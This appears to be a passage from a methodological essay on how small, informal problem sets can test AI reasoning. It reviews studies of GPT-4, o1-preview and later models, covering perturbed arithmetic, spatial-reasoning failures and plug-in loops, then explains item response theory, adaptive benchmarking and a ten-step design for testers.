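Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The effect of new names and numbers is weak evidence for this, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed and the original 100 problems are a small sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops from new names and numbers are not significant under the statistical assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues.

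The drops in score caused by irrelevant remarks are far too large to be chance, but their meaning is debatable. People normally mention things for a reason, so when one problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, a reader might well take the donations into account. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores on these versions, so some of the drop could reflect confusing wording. One of o1-preview's errors is harder to explain that way. It took 10% off a bill because prices had been lower the year before, although the problem gave current prices and asked for the amount due now.

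The question-writing test by Mancoridis and colleagues included some reasoning models from early 2025. Each model first answered a benchmark question correctly, then wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and recognise that they were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's grades were wrong about 25% of the time and o3-mini's about 33%, compared with 23% for the older GPT-4o, so step-by-step reasoning had not obviously solved the problem.

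Mancoridis and colleagues double these rates and call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, but their argument supports only the undoubled rates. A model that rejects its own answer has made at least one mistake, either in answering or in grading. The average rate of 31% is therefore evidence of mistakes in at least 31% of cases, not 62%.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on unpublished physics problems and unfamiliar games, which are a harder test of handling new problems than reworded school arithmetic. We can't assume that such a system still subtracts small kiwis just because o1-mini did in 2024. But these successes don't prove that it would pass every altered version of an easy problem.

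### New problems with checkable working

GPT-6 Astra solved two Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, so it could not have copied the solutions. A computer checked every step of its proofs, so lenient marking cannot explain the result either.

Blind search is not a plausible explanation either. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten reasonable choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. A system that finds a proof for a few hundred dollars must be good at choosing its steps. The size argument is therefore strong here, though it was useless against a leaked set of 30 answers. Block discusses a similar idea from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an explosion of search. He replies that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his point that internal processing matters.

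Choosing good steps in a new problem is much of what people mean by saying that a mathematician understands a subject. A sceptic can still object that the words mean nothing to the system, but that objection would apply however many problems it solved. The sceptic could also point out that the written working may not show how the system found the answer. That matters for claims about its internal model, but it doesn't make the proof less valid or explain how the system found it.

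Checking the working can also expose a weakness that correct answers don't show. Petrov and colleagues found one when they asked models that excelled on the AIME to write full Olympiad proofs.

Solving one new problem with sound working is good evidence that a system has some grasp of the ideas involved. Solving thirty is evidence of a broader grasp, especially if the problems need different ideas, but adds much less if one method solves them all. The same set can show that system A understands part of a subject without showing that system B does not, because B's failures might come from too little computation or a missing tool.

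### What a difference in understanding would look like

Suppose systems A and B both solve 30 ordinary problems, and a tester then gives them an altered version of each. If A understands the subject better, it should still solve the problems when the change is irrelevant and give a new answer when the change matters. B should fail many of the altered versions, often by repeating the answer or method that suited the original. The same pattern should appear with different wordings and topics. Both systems need enough time and the same tools, and people who know the subject should find the altered versions no harder than the originals.

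A difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and Gemma2-27b-it could show up clearly on 30 problems. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original arithmetic problems and 63% when irrelevant remarks were added, while Gemma2-27b-it scored 92% and 30%. If the two models succeeded independently at these rates on 30 altered problems, GPT-4o would typically solve about 13 that Gemma2-27b-it missed, and Gemma2-27b-it would solve about three that GPT-4o missed. The exact paired test gives a 13–3 split a p-value of 0.02.

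Such a result would be good evidence that GPT-4o was more reliable when school arithmetic problems contained distractions. To claim that GPT-4o also had a better internal model, researchers would need evidence from inside both systems, like that of Sahin and colleagues. It would still be wrong to say that Gemma2-27b-it did not understand arithmetic at all, since it solved 88% of the problems when only the names and numbers were new.

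## What can a small, informal set show well?

Davis and Aaronson's problem set could not support statistical conclusions, but they read all 210 answers and argued that doing so allows a detailed analysis of the systems' strengths and weaknesses.

Reading the answers can change how a score should be interpreted. Davis and Aaronson's *“Calculation-Free” Science Problems* (2023), an annotated record of the answers to that set, shows where GPT-4 answered without its plug-in. GPT-4 called Code Interpreter on only three of the 53 problems, so GPT-4 alone earned most of the 34.2 marks credited to GPT-4 with Code Interpreter. This makes the set closer to a test of whether Wolfram Alpha helped. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored 30.7, so there is no sign that it did, although the set was designed to need no calculation.

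### Finding where an answer went wrong

GPT-4's output included every request it sent to a plug-in and every reply. In *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, Marcus and Davis point out that this often lets readers locate the mistake. Sometimes GPT-4 misunderstood the problem, used the wrong formula, or did the arithmetic itself and got it wrong. In a few cases it refused to accept a correct result from the plug-in.

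The most extreme failure came on a problem that required sorting eleven historical items by starting date. GPT-4 queried Wolfram Alpha for the dates of the Hundred Years' War 40 times, in various wordings, then gave up and scored zero. Wolfram Alpha kept returning an earlier conflict, the "Capetian-Plantagenet rivalry" of 1159 to 1259. GPT-4 had used these dates on the previous problem, which required sorting the same items by duration, but they did no harm there because the earlier conflict lasted exactly 100 years. On the problem after the failure, GPT-4 gave the right dates, 1337 to 1453, without calling Wolfram Alpha.

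So GPT-4 did not fail for lack of historical knowledge. A similar loop of 35 calls made it fail a problem about distances from the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter scored 0.96 and 0.98 on these two problems without using its plug-in, so the two loops account for more than half of its 3.5-mark lead on the set.

Other answers ran into trouble at the same point. Wolfram Alpha correctly gave the distance between two stars in metres, but GPT-4 failed in eight calls to get it converted to astronomical units. On a probability problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator, and GPT-4 did not ask for a decimal. A reader who saw only the marks would miss this weakness, because the two loops would look like gaps in history and geography, and the answer with the huge fraction earned full marks. Davis and Aaronson concluded that the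 connection between GPT-4 and the plug-ins needed the most work.

They also described broader patterns. The systems did well with single formulas but often badly on problems that people solve by picturing a scene. They were often weak at combining different calculations, as in a problem about graphite burning in a sealed container, and sometimes had trouble with very large and very small numbers.

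The published marks can be used for a rough check of the claim about picturing. Davis and Aaronson labelled the main science and mathematics in each Arbitrary Numerical problem, and twelve of the 32 labels include three-dimensional or spherical geometry. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha fully solved three of these twelve problems and three of the other twenty. With Code Interpreter, it fully solved five in each group. Neither system solved a smaller share of the geometry problems than of the others.

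The geometry problems that both systems solved mostly involved applying standard formulas, for example to find a satellite's height from the time it takes to orbit. Both failed to work out where a corner of a cube ends up after a particular rotation. "Weak at picturing" therefore describes them better than "weak at geometry", but someone has to judge which problems require picturing, and knowing which ones the systems failed can easily influence that judgement.

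### When several wrong answers are one mistake

In the 2024 test, o1-preview correctly answered the four eclipse questions about an astronaut in the Sea of Tranquility, on the side of the moon that faces the earth. It then gave the same four answers for an astronaut on the far side.

| Eclipse, and where the astronaut looks | Correct on the near side | Correct on the far side | o1-preview on the far side |
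|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar, towards the earth | Night side of the earth, hiding the sun | Moon's surface in starlight | Night side of the earth, hiding the sun |
| Lunar, towards the sun | Night side of the earth, hiding the sun | Moon's surface in starlight | Night side of the earth, hiding the sun |
| Solar, towards the earth | Day side of the earth, with a small moving shadow | Moon's surface in sunlight | Day side of the earth, with a small moving shadow |
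| Solar, towards the sun | Moon's surface in earthlight | The sun | Moon's surface in earthlight |

As Davis explains, o1-preview failed to take into account what the moon itself would block from view. Each question has seven wrong options. If o1-preview had picked among them at random, its four wrong answers would all have matched the near-side answers only once in 2,401 tries. Some options are more tempting than others, so the true figure is less extreme, but one shared cause is still much more likely than four separate ones. (Davis's list of wrong answers also includes one near-side question. This is probably a slip, because his discussion says the near-side answers were right and his total of five errors is correct without it.)

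Bad reasoning can also lead to a right answer. In one problem, Joe lives 100 miles from Walden Pond in Massachusetts, Beth lives 100 miles from Lake Michigan, and they live 10 miles apart. This is impossible because the pond and the lake are too far from each other, but both 2023 systems ignored that distance and said it was possible. The next problem changes the two 100-mile distances to 1,000 miles. The same mistake then gives the right answer, and both systems earned the mark. In 2024, o1-preview got this second problem wrong, so someone who looked only at the marks would conclude that the older systems were better at it.

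On the twelve questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order, o1-preview's working revealed a general method. It looked up each city's longitude (x) and latitude (y) and calculated the signed area of the triangle:

½[(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₁ − x₁y₃)]

The result is positive if the cities run counterclockwise and negative if they run clockwise. Davis tried only three of the twelve questions and credited o1-preview with all of them, because the same method would solve the rest. Without the method, three right answers would have been weak evidence, since random guessing gets three such questions right one time in eight. But nine of the 48 marks that o1-preview received on the Calculation-Free set are predictions based on the assumption that it would have used the method every time.

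Once testers know the method, they can also predict where it will fail. The formula treats the earth as a flat map, split down the middle of the Pacific. Davis suggested asking about a trip from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth and back. Across the Pacific, this route goes west, then south, then back east, which is counterclockwise. On the flat map, Tokyo is east of San Francisco, so the formula gives the answer "clockwise". Davis did not run this test because the question was not in the original set.

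### Did the weaknesses last?

Davis blamed most of o1-preview's errors on poor spatial reasoning. Besides the eclipse mistakes, the model ignored the earth's rotation in a satellite problem and misread the geometry of a house-shaped pentagon. His 2025 test is a better check of this explanation because 17 of its 20 problems were new. The table covers Davis's numerical set and his 2025 set, and compares the problems that Davis and Aaronson labelled as geometry with the rest.

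| System | Geometry solved | Others solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 20 |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 8 of 12 | 16 of 20 |
| o3, 2025 | 7 of 10 | 7⅔ of 10 |
| o4-mini-high without web search, 2025 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| o4-mini-high with web search, 2025 | 8 of 10 | 8⅔ of 10 |

Only o4-mini-high without web search shows a clear weakness in geometry. On the new problems alone, it missed five of the seven geometry problems and one of the ten others (p ≈ 0.035, Fisher's exact test). This is fairly good confirmation for one system, but it is the most favourable of three comparisons, and the other two show little difference.

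All three systems got one new problem wrong, which Davis considered the most striking failure. It involves two regions in the plane, one far to the left and one far to the right. One line cuts both regions in half. A second line has a third of the left region below it and three quarters of the right region below it. The second line is therefore lower than the first on the left and higher on the right, so the two must cross somewhere in between. All three systems answered that the lines could cross anywhere.

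The reused problems provide weaker evidence. All six systems in the table failed a question about when a satellite crosses the plane that contains a certain circle of latitude. Like o1-preview, all three 2025 systems confused crossing this plane with passing directly over the circle. Published answers had evidently not helped them, but six failures on one problem show mainly that it is hard. The 2025 systems all solved the cube problem that o1-preview had failed, but this result is ambiguous because the solution had been online for nearly two years by then.

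Other researchers found similar weaknesses using their own test problems. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 models on questions about compass directions, and even the newer reasoning models were not reliable. As of May 2026, Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no mathematics test later than July 2025, so the evidence on newer systems comes from elsewhere.

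*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) set 22 tasks, divided into 285 subtasks, including joining solid shapes and reshaping terrain so that rain collects in the right places. Without tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6%. Equal scores cannot show why each model fails, so Vira and Harris had an AI judge sort the failures into five kinds. Gemini's most common failure was an answer whose parts were plausible but did not fit together. GPT-5.2 more often declined a task or returned an empty answer. On a different test, in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50%, while people score about 79%.

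Recent models now have little difficulty with simpler spatial problems. On Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Spatial*, which uses a two-dimensional grid, o3 scores 77% and GPT-5.4 scores 99%. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94% on 80 questions.

By late 2026, the weakness differed greatly between leading models. *ROAM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on spatial tasks that include judging the width of gaps and moving objects. Among attempts that had passed two earlier checks, Claude Opus 5.5 got 27 of 54 geometry questions wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got 4 of 68 wrong. But *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 vision benchmarks, found that larger performance gaps remained in tasks that need precise measurements. The weakness that Davis noticed was real and lasted for years, but it no longer applies to AI systems in general.

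The weakness at combining calculations seems to have faded faster. In one of Davis's problems, someone cuts the cord of a swinging pendulum and the bob flies off. Both 2023 systems misunderstood it, o1-preview got one sign wrong, and all three 2025 systems solved it. Results on new problems were less favourable that year. In *Gödel Test* (2025), GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs of three of five new conjectures and failed on the two that required combining techniques. Two failures distributed at random among the five would fall on exactly those two one time in ten. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded on research physics, which requires long chains of calculation, and this suggests that the weakness did not last either.

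### When each system solves what the other misses

In 2023, GPT-4 with each of two plug-ins solved some problems that it missed with the other, and Davis and Aaronson thought the two versions were probably "incomparable in power". Neuropsychologists use a similar argument. A patient known as H.M. could repeat a string of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. His case alone does not prove that the two kinds of memory are separate, because lasting memories might be harder to form, so that any brain damage affects them first. But another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits and still learned normally over longer periods. Psychologists call such a reversal a double dissociation. It is evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly different processes, since no single scale of difficulty can explain both patients.

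The *ROAM-Bench* results show only half of this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on geometry, but both got 44% of the counting questions wrong (8 of 18 and 12 of 27). The other half would be a kind of problem on which Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that a model that is strong on one benchmark tends to be strong on others, so such a reversal would be notable.

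A serious objection to reading the 2023 results this way is that Davis and Aaronson ran each system only once on nearly every problem, and two equally good but erratic systems would also each do better than the other on some problems. The answers to 29 of the Calculation-Free problems provide a test of this, because GPT-4 called neither plug-in on them, so both "systems" were GPT-4 on its own. Their marks still differed on six problems. The version with Wolfram Alpha available did better on four and the one with Code Interpreter on two.

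One of those six was a sorting problem. Both versions listed nearly all the right dates, but one put 85% of the pairs in the right order and the other only 25%. GPT-4's results thus differed between versions on 21% of these problems. On the Arbitrary Numerical set, where the plug-ins mattered more, the two systems' results differed on 19% of the problems if only full marks count. The two kinds of problem are not strictly comparable, because a yes-or-no question is much easier to guess correctly. Even so, finding that each system solves some problems the other fails clearly does not prove that they have different strengths.

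Only repeated runs can show whether a reversal is real. If GPT-4 solved a problem in five new runs out of five with Wolfram Alpha and in none out of five with Code Interpreter, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.008. To confirm the reversal, another problem would have to show the opposite result just as clearly. Two or three runs each are too few, because even three failures against three successes would give a p-value of 0.1. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed one navigation task in all three runs at its "ultra" reasoning setting but succeeded in two runs at "medium", which the paper treats as a sign of inconsistency.

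The systems' working can suggest whether a win that goes against the overall result would recur. Wolfram Alpha's one clear win on the Arbitrary Numerical set was a compound-interest problem that takes a short loop of code. Code Interpreter was well suited to it, but GPT-4 tried to do the loop itself without calling the plug-in and made a mistake. GPT-4 might well have called the plug-in on another run.

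A second win for Wolfram Alpha, by 0.75 marks to none, looks more dependable. The problem is to find the probability that two random points in a huge sphere lie within distance 1 of each other, and the answer is 10⁻²¹. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter tried to estimate this by drawing random points, but it would have needed about 10²¹ pairs to expect a single success. That approach would fail every time, although GPT-4 might not always use it.

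### Patterns found after looking

On the twelve clockwise questions, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter got nine right and GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got five. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 looked up the cities' coordinates and then misjudged their order, while with Code Interpreter it answered from a rough description of the map. Perhaps the coordinates distracted it. But of the ten questions that only one system got right, Code Interpreter got seven and Wolfram Alpha three, which gives a p-value of 0.34, so the difference may be due to chance.

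A reader may also notice that GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha answered "counterclockwise" nine times out of twelve. This could be a tendency, but twelve flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, and the twelve answers came from one conversation.

A reader of 210 answers can group them by subject, length, wording, size of the numbers involved or type of mistake. Even if no real pattern existed, testing twenty independent groupings at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Readers rarely count the groupings they considered and dropped, so they cannot properly correct for how many they tried.

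Some patterns in the 2023 test rest on very few cases. For example, most failures on problems with extremely large or small answers had other recorded causes, such as a wrong formula or a sign error. The far-side mistake is much better supported, because one simple explanation accounts exactly for four wrong answers. That explanation also predicts the answers o1-preview would give about other scenes on the far side, and without such predictions a pattern is hard to distinguish from a coincidence.

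### Can a system's own explanation be trusted?

Much of this analysis relies on what the systems wrote about their answers. Davis and Aaronson warn that a language model may generate an answer and an explanation separately, so that the explanation has nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. They thought they could reasonably trust an explanation under either of two conditions:

1. GPT-4 called a plug-in and used the result in its answer.
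2. The answer was a number that GPT-4 could not simply look up and could get right only by a correct calculation.

Under the second condition, GPT-4 might still have used a different calculation from the one it described, but the researchers saw no reason to think so. This condition helps only when the answer is right, since there are many ways to reach a wrong number.

Neither condition usually holds for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where explanations are much less reliable. On one question about an astronaut on the far side of the moon, GPT-4 correctly explained that this side always faces away from the earth, then answered that the astronaut would see the earth. On the Calculation-Free set, Davis and Aaronson gave full marks for seven correct answers whose explanations they judged wrong or nonsensical, three with Wolfram Alpha and four with Code Interpreter.

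More recent models can also be inconsistent in their written reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on logical proofs that a program can check. The models often wrote false steps that they rejected when given the same steps in isolation. A model that writes a bad step may therefore still be able to recognise the error. This is evidence about consistency and does not settle whether the written steps produced the answer.

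Some conclusions hold whether or not a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. The 40 calls about the Hundred Years' War record what GPT-4 did, so when it listed the right dates and then put the events in the wrong order, anyone could see the contradiction. Readers can also check a proof or a citation without knowing how the model produced it. Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' reports and logs for the second First Proof batch, and Scientific American reports that the systems often left out citations they should have given.

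If a system's wrong answer matches the number that its stated mistake would produce, that explanation of the error is probably accurate. Davis asked about the circle on the earth's surface that passes through Cairo, Beijing and Moscow. The problem was to find the ratio of the surface area inside the circle to the area of the flat disc that the circle bounds. The correct answer is 1.108. By Davis's account, o1-preview assumed that the circle was a great circle, like the equator. That assumption gives a ratio of exactly 2, because the curved surface of a hemisphere has twice the area of its flat base.

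A tester can also check a suspected cause of a failure by asking the question differently. Lemmata's *Shapes vs. Words* describes a geometry puzzle that Gemini failed because it did not check whether some faces of a solid lay in the same plane. When asked instead how many faces the solid had, Gemini answered correctly three times out of four. This suggests it could do the geometry but did not always make the check. Four attempts are too few, though, to show how much the new wording helped.

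## How can a few problems be made to say more?

The two plug-ins earned equal marks on 67 of Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems, so those problems did not distinguish between them. A tester who could predict which problems were likely to distinguish between two systems would need far fewer problems.

### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Exam designers make such predictions with item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Each problem also has a discrimination, a, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In the two-parameter version of the theory, the probability of a right answer is

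P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a system's ability equals the problem's difficulty, its chance of solving the problem, P, is 50%. Suppose system A has an ability of 0.5 and system B has an ability of −0.5, and we compare two problems that both have a discrimination of 2.

| Problem | A solves it | B solves it | Only A solves it | Only B solves it | Typical split on 30 such problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
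| Easy (b = −2) | 99% | 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 1–0 |
| Well matched (b = 0) | 73% | 27% | 53% | 7% | 16–2 |

A 16–2 split has a p-value of 0.001 by the exact paired test, while a 1–0 split is no evidence. The systems and the number of problems are the same in both rows.

The theory also measures how much one answer adds to an estimate of ability. This quantity, the Fisher information, is

a²P(1 − P)

A problem provides the most information when its difficulty equals the system's ability. That maximum is a²/4, where a is the problem's discrimination. For a system with an ability of 0, the well-matched problem provides 1 unit of information and the easy one provides 0.07, so it takes about 14 easy problems to replace one well-matched problem. Discrimination matters just as much because the formula squares it. If the well-matched problem had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 2, it would provide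 a sixteenth as much information.

### A benchmark cut to 100 questions

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this theory to shorten several large benchmarks, including MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They collected the marks of 395 language models on every question and used three quarters of the models to fit a version of the formula with several kinds of ability. They then grouped questions with similar characteristics into 100 clusters, picked the question closest to the centre of each cluster, and weighted it by the cluster's size.

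A new model answers only the 100 chosen questions. The fitted formula predicts how it would do on the rest, and the final estimate combines this prediction with the weighted score. The estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the full score on average, even for models newer than those used to fit the formula. In a test on 99 models, only one estimate, for an extremely weak model, was off by more than 4 points. By comparison, a plain average over 100 random questions would typically be off by about 4 points for a model that gets 60% right.

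An average error of 2 points is still too large to rank two models that are one point apart. The method also estimates only the score on MMLU, so any bias in how people chose the 14,000 questions carries over into the estimate.

### Tests that adapt to the system

A computer can also choose each question based on the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated a model's ability after every answer, then gave it the unused question that was most informative at that ability level. Questions therefore tend to get harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

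They tested the method on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. They mainly measured how well a version's results on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten random questions and ordinary percentage scores, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring by estimated ability instead reduced the error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the full method was only slightly better than random questions with ordinary scores (8.3 places against 9.1), so it helps most when the test is short.

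Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty questions, because questions with wrong answer keys often have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive question selection on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. In the 5,600-question version used, 41 adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score to within 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 48 adaptive questions did slightly worse than 100 random ones (2.3 points against 2.1). Adaptive selection therefore saved about half the questions in a short random test, which is a fairer measure of its benefit than the saving over the full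 benchmark.

A tester who only wants a ranking can use even fewer problems by concentrating on models that are close in performance. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ranked four models at a time on tasks such as summarising and translation, and stopped testing a pair once its order was clear. They used 87 questions on average across the four models, about 2% of what a full test would take. They found no clear winner in 51% of pairs, compared with 26% for a full test. When they did find a winner, the result agreed with the full test 99% of the time.

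### Why a new set cannot use these methods directly

All of these methods depend on earlier results. Hofmann and colleagues used marks from 102 models to calibrate their questions, which means estimating each question's difficulty and discrimination. Li and colleagues used marks from more than 3,000 models. Balkır and colleagues calculate that calibration saves more resources than it uses only after about 70 further models have taken the test.

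The new system must also resemble the earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) estimates scores on seven benchmarks from a tenth of the questions. One experiment calibrates the method on models from the weaker half of a leaderboard and tests it on the top 30%.

| How they chose and scored the questions | Typical error, similar models (points) | Typical error, stronger models (points) |
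|---|---|---|
| Their own method, which picks the most predictive questions | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| The *tinyBenchmarks* method | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The best method for familiar models was by far the worst for stronger ones, while random questions worked about equally well for both. Unfamiliar model families can cause the same problem. Balkır and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to choose a fixed set of informative questions, then ranked three models from other companies with it. The ranking was perfect on five of nine measures. On one TruthfulQA measure, it put two of the three pairs in the wrong order every time, and the errors could not be detected from the results.

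Hofmann and colleagues point out that the formula gives the same maximum difficulty to all problems that no earlier model has solved. These are often the problems that matter most in comparing the newest systems.

Someone who has just written 30 problems has no earlier results to use. Fitting the two-parameter formula would require estimating 60 numbers for the problems and two for the systems, but one run of each system gives only 60 marks. The tester can still aim for medium difficulty by trying the problems on a third system of roughly similar strength and replacing those it always or never solves. This requires writing some extra problems, and the third system should not be related to either system being compared, because screening can put models related to the screening system at a disadvantage.

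### Ten steps for a tester with 30 problems

The following steps need no calibration, but each has a cost.

1. Define a pool, such as every exercise in four textbooks, and draw from it at random, so that the intervals apply to the whole pool. The problems may be duller than hand-written ones, and the systems have probably met some of them in training.
2. Write down the marking rule and the main comparison before any run, so that nobody can pick the most flattering version afterwards. This takes time, and a rule written early will sometimes fit an unexpected answer badly.
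3. Keep the problems private until the last run, to prevent leaks. Fewer people can then check them for mistakes, and the company behind a commercial system still receives them.
4. Take the problems from many sources, since variants of one idea count as little more than one problem. Each problem then needs a fresh idea.
5. Where the question is why a system fails, write matched pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one feature. If a system solves one version and fails the other, the feature is the likely cause. The set then covers fewer different problems.
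6. Have a sceptic and an enthusiast write the problems together, to guard against one person's bias. They will need time to agree.
7. Give both systems the same tools, time and money, so that the result does not just reflect the budget. One system may then do worse than it would in its maker's own software.
8. Run each problem several times to separate steady differences from lucky ones. Five runs of two systems on 30 problems produce 300 answers to mark, which is manageable if most answers are numbers.
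9. Remove the systems' names and shuffle the answers before marking, so that the markers' expectations cannot affect the scores. Someone else has to prepare the answers, and a familiar writing style may still give a system away.
10. Publish every problem, answer and mark, so that others can recount them. After that, the problems are of little use for testing later systems, which may have trained on them.

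One of the 2023 problems shows why the marking rule should be set before the results are seen. The problem was to calculate how long a standard WiFi connection would take to transmit a human genome. Aaronson's answer was about 4 minutes, at two bits for each letter of the genetic code. A reader of his blog objected that the usual file format uses about eight bits per letter, which would give 16 minutes. Another pointed out that a particular person's genome has two copies of each chromosome, which doubles the time. Davis replied that both systems had made the same assumption as the authors, so the authors never had to decide whether to accept another answer. If a system had answered "16 minutes", they would have had to make a rule after seeing the result.

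Some steps conflict. Exercises drawn at random from a textbook come from a defined pool but aren't private, and writing new problems to keep them private means giving up that pool. A compromise is to draw exercises at random and rewrite them, changing the situation as well as the numbers.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) shows how a larger test can be planned in advance. It sets out the design of a 600-item translation test for two Namibian languages before reporting any scores. The plan lists the sources, allows at most three items based on any one user's messages, and fixes the scoring method. The headline score will come from 180 items that developers promise not to look at while building their systems. Those items will also be public, so this protection depends on developers keeping their promise.

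### Thirty unrelated problems or fifteen matched pairs?

Suppose two testers want to compare systems A and B and measure how much an irrelevant remark harms each one's performance. The first writes 30 unrelated problems and puts a remark in half of them. The second writes 15 problems, each in two versions, one with a remark and one without.

The standard errors below are based on four assumptions. A system's success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points from problem to problem, as it would if the system solved half the problems 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. The gap between the two systems varies by the same amount. Results on the two versions of a problem have a correlation r of 0.74, which is Qiu's figure for variants of one arithmetic template. There are enough runs to make chance variation between runs negligible.

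| Quantity | 30 unrelated problems | 15 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gap between A and B | 40 × √(1/30) = 7.3 points | 40 × √((1 + r)/30) = 9.6 points |
| Effect of the remark on one system | 40 × √(2/15) = 14.6 points | 40 × √(2(1 − r)/15) = 7.4 points |

For an 80% chance of detection, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The smallest effects that each design can reliably detect are therefore:

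| Question | 30 unrelated problems | 15 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is better overall? | 20 points | 27 points |
| Does the remark harm a given system? | 41 points | 21 points |
| Does it harm one system more than the other? | 41 points | 21 points |

The pairs are worse for the overall comparison because they count as only about 17 independent problems. But they are twice as good for measuring the remark's effect, because a problem's difficulty cancels out when the tester compares its two versions. In the 2024 arithmetic tests, irrelevant remarks lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points. A tester would almost certainly detect an effect of that size with the matched pairs, but only about 60% of the time with the unrelated problems.

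The advantage depends on repeated runs. With five runs per problem instead of many, the smallest detectable effect of the remark on one system rises from 21 points to about 25. With a single run it rises to 37, because luck on one version does not cancel luck on the other. The advantage also depends on the two versions being closely related. If their correlation were only 0.3, the smallest detectable effect would be about 34 points even with unlimited runs. These figures are slightly optimistic for such small sets because they use the bell curve.

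The first tester's design is better for someone who only wants to know which system to use, and the second tester's is better for someone who wants to know what makes a system fail.

### How to report the result

Software can do part of the reporting. The library that Chandrahas describes turns a table of marks into one line with the gap, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of problems. Readers of a small comparison also need to know where the problems came from, what exactly the testers ran, and which observations they made only after seeing the answers. A report on an invented comparison might read:

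Two physicists, one an enthusiastic user of system A and the other sceptical of both systems, drew 30 problems at random from the 640 mechanics exercises in four first-year textbooks. They gave each one a new situation and new numbers, and showed the problems to nobody else before the test. From 3 to 5 November 2026, they ran each system five times on every problem, with Python, no web access and a limit of $2 per run. They had decided beforehand to count a problem as solved if at least three of the five final answers were correct. Two markers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. System A solved 21 problems and system B solved 13. A solved nine that B missed, and B solved one that A missed (exact paired test, p = 0.02). A's lead was 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 44. This is good evidence that A, with these settings, is better at rewritten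 textbook problems in mechanics, but its advantage could be small or large. The test did not cover other branches of physics or measure understanding. Four of B's failures involved rotating frames of reference, but the physicists noticed this pattern only when they read the answers and have not tested it on new problems. They have published all 30 problems, all 300 answers and every mark.
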